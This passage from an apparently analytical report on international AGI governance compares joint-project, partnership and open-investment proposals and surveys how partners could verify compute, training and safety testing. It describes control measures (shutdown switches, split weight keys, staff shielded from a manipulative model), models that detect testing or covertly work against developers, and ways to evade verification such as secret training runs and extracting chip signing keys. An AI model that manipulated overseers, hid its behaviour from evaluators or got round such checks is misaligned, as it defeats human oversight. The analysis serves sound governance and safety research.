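MacAskill probably doesn't intend this. His summary of the proposal includes a second test that is missing from the draft treaty, requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. With nine founders, that means six, so any four could block a decision. The four chip countries could do so together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This second test provides nearly all the protection against the United States. Intelsat's negotiators solved the problem differently, by requiring a fixed number of votes from other members.

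Even with the second test, the United States could block any major decision, since its partners could never hold more than 48% of the votes. If they came to think a model's existing rules were unsafe, they could not change them without American consent. The size and timing of training runs aren't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could set both within a safety policy that needed two-thirds of the votes.

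MacAskill adds some physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries could use switches to shut down its data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. The draft doesn't require the United States to be one of the six, so six other founders could in principle unlock the weights.

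American officials would probably object to that, and perhaps to the switches too. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same proposal, MacAskill suggests that each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. The United States would find this easier to accept, but it would protect the other founders less, because the United States could carry on with its own chips.

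### Would a monopoly stop the race?

If only one project may build advanced AI, its staff don't have to worry that a careless rival will overtake them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that merging Western projects would reduce racing among them, but think the gain might be small. Teams within one project can still compete, and governments could restrain several companies by regulating them. Competition also gives developers reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models in 2025 only because they were separate companies.

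Combining Western chips in one project might lengthen the American lead over China and so allow a longer pause, but China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the model. Hadshar and Davidson also warn that a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause when it mattered most.

Merging all the Western developers would leave a race between two blocs, with governments more directly involved. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two fully hostile teams still have a 50% chance of disaster. MAGIC would avoid such a race by including China, if China and the United States could agree on it.

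### What one project could add to safety

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI development, but describes how an American government project could be made safer. One advantage of such a project is that it could set a single standard for when to stop. Under their 2025 safety policies, OpenAI was to run new tests each time a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in methods) doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind sixfold. Anthropic's policy also let it lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead, a reason that wouldn't apply to a project without competitors.

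Under her plan, any technician who suspected an imminent danger could ask a designated colleague to halt training at once. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The technician might have to send a report to the project's auditors and risk analysts within the hour, and the board would be told of any credible threat a few hours later.

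The board would consist mainly of experts on AI risk, and Congress would give it legal powers. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each model before and after the first stage of training, before staff used it for their own research, and whenever they gave it more access to other systems. Each time, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead was safe. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because people who decide how to handle a risk may let other goals affect how they judge it.

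Hastings-Woodhouse would also have the project prepare for diplomatic crises, limit how far AI could automate its own research and develop ways to verify an international agreement, in case the United States decided to stop racing. She doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so the project would probably have to pause if the board kept to its rules.

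Most of these measures don't require a monopoly. A law could require every company to protect staff who report dangers, accept independent audits and get approval at the same stages. A monopoly would mainly let the project pause without anyone else in the West overtaking it, though China still could if it had stayed out.

Some of the measures would also be harder to use in an international project. No legislature has authority over nine countries, so none could give an international board the legal powers that Congress can give an American one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to disconnect the data centres from outside networks for security, which she notes would rule out shutting them down remotely. The partners in MacAskill's proposal would then need trusted people at each site to operate their switches. A remote connection would avoid that, but an attacker might use it too.

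### Concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson conclude, very tentatively, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, so the gap between its capabilities and everyone else's could grow. Someone inside might secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, and fewer independent experts would be able to notice.

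One remedy would be to let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. Boards, audits and limits on political lobbying could also help. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the project could abandon any of these once it became powerful. Unlike a company that has to keep selling good products to survive competition, a monopoly could break its promise to share its technology and still survive.

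MacAskill proposes putting several democracies in charge. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that if AGI could quickly build much more capable successors, the first project to have it might become a world government in practice. It could automate most of the economy, build an army and prevent anyone else from catching up. They don't know how likely this is, but think the possibility is a reason for several governments to share control under temporary rules. MacAskill's draft treaty would require permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

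A simple calculation illustrates the benefit of a coalition. Suppose that each leader of a democracy has an independent 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would all have to agree, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

This calculation treats the leaders as independent, but they are not. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on the article, noted that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with political opponents at home, so the same movement could win power in several countries. The calculation also assumes that every leader must consent. Under the 52% rule, the American president could make most decisions without the others, so the chance would still be 20% for those decisions. The coalition offers much more protection on major decisions, if the treaty includes the founders' second test.

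Choosing democracies as members also has a drawback. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join, the figure was 31%. They use this to argue against giving every country a vote, but excluding countries means that the project would rule on behalf of billions of people who had no say in it. Support for authoritarian rule is also substantial among the likely members.

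### Slow decisions and stolen models

International institutions often take years to set up. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but a round of trade talks among 125 participants that began in 1986 took 91 months. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be especially difficult, because a few countries have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments.

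Cihon and colleagues were writing about bodies that make rules, but their concerns about centralisation also apply to a joint laboratory. Lobbyists can influence a central institution more easily because they have only one to deal with. It may also adapt badly when circumstances change, and a public failure could discredit better proposals. But a central body can avoid duplicated work and conflicting rules, and small countries can more easily take part in one organisation than in dozens. Still, they warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than none.

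MacAskill would reduce delay by starting with nine countries and letting the United States decide most matters. Forethought explains elsewhere that the aim is to give other countries influence over only a few important decisions. This would probably make the project faster, but largely by making it less international. The plan also wouldn't help if the project chose the wrong approach to safety and no other team was allowed to try a different one. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership, though a network would be harder to secure.

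Having a single project might improve security or make it worse. One project has fewer systems to defend than several companies, and governments could help protect it. But it would be a more valuable target, and a very large project could employ more people who might leak its secrets than the separate companies would. Hadshar and Davidson think theft would become more difficult but that China would try harder, so they can't tell whether the risk would fall.

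International partners increase the number of people the project has to trust. The spy Klaus Fuchs, for example, came to the Manhattan Project with the British team. Four of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal are outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Dividing the weights among the founding countries would help against a single dishonest government, but not against a spy who understood how the project had trained its models.

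### Countries outside the project

A monopoly needs the consent of countries that could build their own AGI, or some way to stop them. Under MacAskill's plan, countries in good standing could buy access to approved models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. They would also get a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all trade related to AI.

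The shares for countries in good standing would be small. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.026% of the project from the first half. A country with a tenth of their combined population would get another 0.5%. These shares could still be worth a lot if AGI transformed the economy, but they would probably not be enough to persuade China to give up its own frontier AI.

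China would also have reason to doubt that the benefits would last. It would have to stop training its most powerful models now in return for later profits and access. The project could decide by a two-thirds vote that China was no longer in good standing, and the United States alone might hold two-thirds of the votes. China's own developers might have fallen far behind by then. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds in 1946.

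MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, so he would let it buy shares as an ordinary member. Hausenloy and colleagues would offer China a leading role from the start. Under Belfield's more gradual plan, the United States and its allies would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it worked and merge their remaining projects into it before seeking agreements with adversaries.

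### Why would the United States agree?

The United States already leads in AI, so it would need a reason to share control. MacAskill offers several. Partners would pay part of the cost, contribute researchers and promise the project the most advanced chips. If that wasn't enough, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. He suggests that the other democracies agree on terms before approaching the United States, so that they could bargain as a group.

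MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but argues that they wouldn't have to be very credible because the United States would give up so little. This is also the plan's main weakness. The easier it is for the United States to accept, the less it can do to prevent one country from controlling superintelligence, which is what MacAskill fears. Strengthening the founders' veto would help, but the partners would then need more credible threats.

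American leaders might accept tighter limits if they expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly. MacAskill thinks this expectation would make a joint project more likely, but that leaders are more likely to see AI as an ordinary major technology, like electricity or the internet. If they do, sharing costs would be a stronger argument for a joint project than fear.

So far, the American government has shown interest in much looser cooperation. In October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use AI in science and give researchers more access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The initiative doesn't give other governments a say in how American companies build frontier models. Miotti sees "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation", though he hopes the danger will change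 that.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about his proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI's ability to improve AI software will have a fairly modest effect, and that companies will solve alignment because customers want reliable products. In that case, the project would concentrate power without making AI much safer. Forethought does not currently plan to develop the proposal further, but MacAskill thinks a detailed design could be useful if a crisis suddenly made governments willing to act.

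Other researchers want to spread control more widely. In AI Futures' *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down and make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies can reach the frontier. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes opening AI companies to investors around the world.

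## Could countries share in AGI without one controlling project?

Countries without a leading AI company could build advanced AI together, as 29 researchers and policy experts proposed in 2025. They could also buy shares in the companies that are already ahead, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests. A joint project might train one model close to the frontier, but would struggle to stay there on any budget proposed so far. Shareholders would get some of the profits from AGI but little say over it, and the company's home government would keep most of its power.

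### A partnership of bridge powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. It names no members, though most of the computing power it counts on is in the European Union.

Abecassis and colleagues think that such countries could fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid foreign models. But if they rely on American or Chinese models, they could lose access or get inferior versions, and the supplier could copy their data. The fear of losing access is reasonable, since the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026.

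A cheaper solution is to download models with published weights, which nobody can take back. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the licences can forbid important uses. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, rules out most military uses. They also expect security agencies to stop companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough, and much of their case depends on this prediction. They estimate that open models trail closed ones by three months for some capabilities and by more than six months in general. If the lag stays that short, a country can get most of the benefit for very little money, and the partnership mainly protects it in case publication stops.

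The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, so that good researchers could work side by side. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might receive rights to the models in proportion. Governments would oversee the managers but let them act without waiting for a consensus. Abecassis and colleagues don't say how members would vote or who could stop a release. They let the founders decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. Intelsat's members argued for years about questions like these.

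The partnership would still depend on the United States for most of its chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. This is less urgent than depending on American models, because an American company can cut off a model overnight, while chips already installed keep working, though they become outdated within a few years.

### How it would reach the frontier

The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can split the cost of training one model and each pay to run it at home. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion.

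The members would also pool data. Most training data is public, but developers pay experts to write and label some of the most useful material, and the members could share that expense.

Researchers may be harder to get. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either work outside the United States and China or originally came from another country. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many of them with high pay, plenty of computing power and a commitment to responsible development. The partnership could approach all 87, but some have settled in California, so the number is a poor guide to how many would come.

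Finally, the partnership would bet on new methods instead of matching American spending. It might look for better ways to make models reason, or make AI reliable enough for industries that can't tolerate mistakes. Abecassis and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. DeepSeek is a weaker example than it looks because it still needed billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure, according to the *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that also wants a joint European project.

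If the partnership succeeded, it would add another competitor to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two fully hostile teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when nobody knows how capable anyone is. Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to make rival companies more responsible, because they would have to compete with it for researchers. But, like Anthropic, the partnership might also speed everyone up.

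### "CERN for AI" and RAISE

The Centre for Future Generations has described a possible European project in more detail. It published its first proposal for a "CERN for AI" in September 2024, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*. It followed this with *Building CERN for AI* in early 2025.

Universities and companies across Europe would carry out the institution's less sensitive research programmes, led by directors with unusual freedom to hire people and award grants. The Centre borrowed this system from DARPA, the American defence research agency. Each director would spend three months refining and defending a plan, then have five to seven years to carry it out. The institution's own teams would train the large models and do any work that others could misuse, often at a secure site. At least a quarter of the institution's resources would go to basic research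 on making AI reliable and understandable.

Unlike CERN, which publishes its results, this institution would share less as its models became more dangerous. It would start by publishing model weights, then license them to approved companies, and finally keep the weights of the riskiest models private and let customers use those models only through its own servers.

A board of government representatives would set the strategy and stay out of daily decisions. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members alongside European countries. Important decisions, such as admitting new members, could require supermajorities of both the full members and the founders, much like the double requirement in MacAskill's summary of his proposal.

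The Centre recommends a Joint Undertaking as the legal basis. This is a type of body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It can take public and private money, include countries outside the EU, sell products and set its own salaries. It is much faster to create than an organisation that needs its own treaty. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for Europe's supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. Hiring took longer, and EU auditors found that EuroHPC missed its recruitment target in 2023 and had only 36 staff. The Centre blames EuroHPC's self-imposed restrictions and unclear rules about who was responsible for hiring.

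The Centre estimates that its proposed institution would need €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI. So far, the Commission has created something far smaller, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which it launched as a pilot in November 2025. *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025) describes RAISE as a "virtual European institute" that would coordinate computing power, data, researchers and funding.

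The pilot has €107 million, and another €600 million is to buy computing time at the EU's planned "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. Together, these sums are about 2% of what the Centre wanted. The Commission also hopes to double what the EU's main research programme spends on AI, to more than €3 billion a year, but that money would be spread over many separate projects.

The Centre for Future Generations had urged the Commission to make RAISE an independent body with its own research teams in one place. In *The RAISE trilemma*, published in October 2025, the Centre welcomed the Commission's frankness about how far behind Europe was, but complained that the strategy was "trying to do too many things at once". RAISE could help academics get computing power, turn research into products or become a frontier laboratory. The Centre thought RAISE might manage the first, considered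 a network that decides by consensus too slow for the second, and said RAISE was not set up for the third.

RAISE has since developed mostly as a service for scientists. In October 2026 it opened a hub where they can find data, computing power and collaborators, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). The Commission also invited companies and foundations to donate resources such as computing time and access to models. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral were among the first to pledge. The donations may help researchers, but the Commission had promised that RAISE would strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, and Nvidia and Google DeepMind belong to the American industry on which Europe already depends.

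### Could a partnership keep up?

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. The table shows how quickly the four companies would spend the European budgets, assuming a euro is worth $1.20.

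| European budget | Amount | Time for the four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | An hour and a half |
| RAISE's gigafactory time | €600 million | Eight and a half hours |
| Planned EU funding for gigafactories | €20 billion | 12 days |
| "CERN for AI", first three years | €35 billion | Three weeks |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Europeans, because the American companies are also building data centres to serve their customers, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. A partnership that only trained models could spend much less. The €25 billion (about $30 billion) that the Centre set aside for data centres would pay for the leading cluster of 2028 if Abecassis and colleagues are right about its cost.

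It would not pay for the clusters after that. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of the leading cluster grows by a factor of 1.9 each year, which would bring it to about $39 billion in 2029 and $74 billion in 2030. The project would also have to pay for experiments, failed training runs and staff, and to replace its AI chips, which last only about four years.

The projections may also be too low. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method behind them has significant limitations, and note that Amodei had predicted training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own figure for that year. Their trend implies that the largest run will cost about $38 billion in 2030, while MacAskill expects it to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

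Separating the cost of training models from the cost of running them may make less sense as AI does more of the research. A company with many chips can use them to run many AI systems that do research, so the data centres it built for customers can also help it develop the next model. A partnership that paid only for training would lack this advantage.

The European chips are also late. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The plan has since grown to seven, but a dispute over the EU's 2028–2034 budget has held it up (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, 2026). Even once the gigafactories are built, a joint project could not use all of their computing power. The Centre for Future Generations expects individual governments and businesses to control at least 83% of it, which would leave the EU at most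 85,000 of the first 500,000 chips to assign.

A partnership with €35 billion could perhaps produce a model near the frontier once. To stay there, its budget would have to roughly double every year, and European governments have not yet agreed on the first instalment. If the project fell short, the money would still buy useful data, trained researchers and better public services, as Abecassis and colleagues argue, but RAISE and the gigafactories could provide most of those things without a frontier model.

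### Open Global Investment

Nick Bostrom would let other countries buy into the companies that are already at the frontier. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a working paper from 2025, has five elements:

1. People, funds and governments all over the world can buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI. Even rivals of the host country may invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country.
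2. Legal and physical safeguards make it difficult for the host government to seize the company or its foreign investors' shares.
3. The company has stronger internal oversight than an ordinary large corporation. It might also be a public benefit corporation, whose directors can put its public mission ahead of profit.
4. The host government regulates the company, and can block dangerous research or products. It could also form a partnership with the company.
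5. Governments add international agreements to whatever extent they find desirable and feasible.

Bostrom describes this as basically the status quo, with some improvements. Anyone who can buy American shares can already own part of Alphabet or Microsoft. Anthropic was private when he wrote, but its shares began trading in November 2026.

The second element would require the most change. A company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad, where the American government couldn't easily take them. Several foreign governments could also hold keys to a shutdown system. Suppose nine countries each send a regular signal to the data centres, which stop if they receive fewer than four signals. At least six countries would then have to withhold their signals to shut the data centres down. Bostrom also expects wealthy and powerful Americans to defend the company's property rights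 if they own shares in it.

He doesn't take a position on whether there should be one such company or several. With only one, the American government might suppress its competitors or merge them into it, which would recreate most of the problems of a monopoly. With several, no single project would be in control, but the companies would still be racing.

### Bostrom's case if AGI is near

The main advantage of this model is speed. Governments could spend years negotiating a treaty for a joint project, whereas companies, stock markets and property law already exist. Private investors would provide much of the money, and the companies' leaders would have less reason to resist than if a government took over their work.

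A US government "Manhattan Project" for AGI would give the state sole control and shut out the 96% of the world's population who live outside the United States. Bostrom compares this model with open investment in AGI companies using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to almost 1, where one person has everything. He puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. An American project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any would score 0.96. Open investment is therefore slightly less unequal, though both are extremely unequal by this measure. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the gains further, but most of the revenue would go to the host country.

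A company could keep secrets more easily than a CERN for AGI, because it wouldn't have to employ people from every member state. It might also make decisions faster. An Intelsat for AGI would have only countries as members, whereas Bostrom would let individuals and private companies invest as well. He concedes that governments might find an intergovernmental project more legitimate, and that China might be more willing to give up its own AI efforts for one.

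He argues that American courts protect property rights better than treaty rights. Congress can override a treaty, just as it overrode Roosevelt's promises to Britain. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue.

One of Bostrom's own examples shows how little that might be worth. In an 1868 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but it seized them less than ten years later, after prospectors found gold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A foreign government that lost its shares in an AGI company might likewise win a payment many years later, but it would not get back its influence over AGI, which by then might be far more valuable.

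### Do shareholders govern?

Shareholders often have very little control. Bostrom suggests that a company could issue some shares with one vote each and others with 1,000. If one share in a hundred carried 1,000 votes, their owners would have 91% of the votes. He reserves the 1,000-vote shares for founders and for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI, so most foreign investors might get a share of the profits but almost no say.

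Some readers raised similar objections when Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong. One had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, and recalled that a manager would have held the voting rights of investors like him. Another worried that the people who build a superintelligence could train it to favour them over the other shareholders.

Bostrom replied that insiders also abuse their positions in governments, universities and charities, and that critics would need to show that companies are worse. He also compared fund managers who vote on behalf of millions of investors to elected politicians. These replies address the charge that companies are unusually corrupt, but they don't show that a foreign shareholder could stop a company from doing something dangerous.

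Other commenters objected to rewarding founders and early investors who they thought had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answered that societies should be reluctant to confiscate what people earned under existing rules, but that governments could tax enormous gains more heavily. He opposed taxes approaching 100%, which would amount to expropriation.

### The host government's power

A company with powerful foreign shareholders would still have to obey the country it operates in. Bostrom acknowledges that the American government could forbid such a company from selling its best models abroad. But he argues that open investment has an advantage over a government project because it creates a "dual veto", under which nothing goes ahead unless both the company and the government want it to.

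Americans may hold both vetoes, which is a problem for other countries. A dual veto could stop the government from using a company's AI to seize power, if the company refused to help. But it would not help a country that had lost access to AI, because the American government can impose an export ban without the company's consent. Foreign shareholders might then still receive dividends but lose access to the technology. Data centres abroad and shared shutdown keys would give their governments some leverage, but the American government would first have to allow these arrangements.

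A country that fears being cut off might therefore want its own model, even one weaker than the American models. It could also hold shares in American companies, so that it benefits if they end up with most of the profits from AI.

Another commenter asked whether the model could work in China, where investors have weaker legal protection. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would fit his model only if foreign investors could reasonably trust it to respect their rights. His reply clarifies which companies fit the model, but not what to do if a Chinese company is ahead.

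Shares could also make rivals less eager to race, since each would gain something if the other won. The effect would probably be small. In the invented example of developers A and B, being careful became the best choice in every case only when each had more than 37.5% of the other's gains, nearly twice the limit Bostrom suggests for a country. Bostrom admits that investment alone is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own AGI projects, though he thinks it might reduce their urgency. He adds that a rival that already owned part of the leading company might find it easier to stop if the danger of racing became overwhelmingly clear.

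## How could partners check one another and protect what they share?

Partners could already count the chips in a data centre and let outside evaluators watch how a developer tests its models. Checking what the developer trains on those chips is harder, and most methods for doing so are still being researched. All of these methods require a developer to reveal something to prove that it is behaving well, and what it reveals may help a rival.

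This problem arose when Anthropic let evaluators at METR study, between August and October 2026, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible reason, but the redactions left rivals unable to check for themselves how fast Anthropic was moving, which is what they would most want to know under a pacing agreement.

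Partners might want to verify how much computing a developer uses and where, what it is training, and whether it follows agreed safety practices. A developer could pass one of these checks and fail another, for example by staying within a computing limit but skipping its safety tests.

### Counting chips

Physical inspection can already show how much computing power a partner has without exposing any code. Large data centres show up on satellite photographs, and inspectors could visit them, count the chips and compare the electricity supply with what the owner has declared.

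How much an owner could hide depends on where the limit is set. In the table, each chip is assumed to perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 from 2022 achieves in training, and to draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Newer chips are faster, so a cheat would need fewer of them.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
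| 10²⁴ FLOP, the proposed limit outside MAGIC | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, Belfield's figure for the largest runs | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A site drawing 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station, would be very hard to hide. But a training run could break MAGIC's limit while drawing 0.4 megawatts, less than many office buildings use, so inspectors who relied on satellites would probably miss it.

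To catch smaller training runs, the partners would need a register that tracks every advanced chip from the factory to its current owner. Under the START I arms control treaty, American and Russian inspectors were stationed around the clock at certain sites in each other's countries and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Inspectors could watch advanced chip factories in the same way because there are few of them, though a chip is much easier to smuggle out than a missile.

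No international register of AI chips exists yet, and chips are already being smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In one place, 140,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks, and even 10,000 could finish one of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. A register would presumably miss fewer chips than export controls do, but it could miss very few if it were to enforce a low limit on training compute.

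### Chips that report their use

A count of chips doesn't show what the owner is doing with them, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Some of the technology for checking how chips are used exists. Recent Nvidia chips can use a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the low-level software they are running, which lets someone elsewhere check whether the owner has altered that software. This is still far from a system that rival governments would trust to report on training.

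The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one such system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It would work roughly like this:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
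3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer shows where in its records each one belongs.
4. Inspectors rerun short stretches of the training to check that the records are genuine. They could do this on a computer at the developer's own site, so that the weights never leave.

The sample can be small. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its registered chips for a secret run, and any fingerprint from that run would expose it. Inspectors who check n chips catch the developer with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Checking 92 chips would give them a 60% chance, the rate at which a fine began to deter both developers in the invented example of A and B. Checking 300 would give them 95%. If the developer used only 0.1% of its chips, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 to have the same 95% chance.

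These odds apply only to registered chips that report accurately. Inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about, and owners have years to tamper with registered ones. In 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys that some server processors use to sign their reports. Inspectors would therefore still need seals, cameras and surprise visits.

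### Proving a test without showing the model

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the power of each other's nuclear explosions without learning how the bombs worked. The closest equivalent for AI may be a cryptographic proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system called FlashProve. A developer first commits to a model, in effect by publishing a fingerprint of its weights. When a tester sends a question, the developer returns the answer with a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. The tester can check the proof without seeing the weights. If customers later receive proofs tied to the same fingerprint, the developer can't pass a safety test with one model and sell them another.

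FlashProve is a prototype, and its proofs are expensive. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, a safety test that normally costs $10,000 in computing would cost $700,000 to $950,000, which a large developer could afford occasionally. If the same overhead applied to training, a $1 billion run would cost at least $70 billion to prove.

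A developer could also cheat without forging anything, by committing to a harmless model and never mentioning a more dangerous one. The proof shows which model was tested, but not whether the test was any good or whether the developer has other models. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could be one of several tools for verifying pacing. They would make most sense alongside a count of chips, which limits how much computing power a developer has left for a secret model.

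### Evaluators inside the company

Whether a developer follows safety practices depends largely on its staff and procedures, so someone has to be on site to check. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses too much. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, as in the Hugging Face attack. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors all its models and how it responds to warnings. In addition, some models can tell when they are being tested. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pacing.

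Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to quite different terms with outside evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the arrangement Anthropic announced in October. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of terms for any of OpenAI's four November agreements, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from the other three.

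| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks | Six people with company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in predefined categories, and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
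| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | No published results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Versions of the model saved during that run, and monitoring records | Independent publication; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
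| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

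OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It says the agreements fulfill its promises under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Judging by the published terms, that criticism seems right.

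The evaluators won the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. These disclosures reveal few of the company's secrets and help readers judge how far to trust the results.

METR had a similar right in its November assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the predefined categories in the October terms. METR began the work in August, before those terms existed, so its next assessment should be a better test of them.

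### What evaluators can detect

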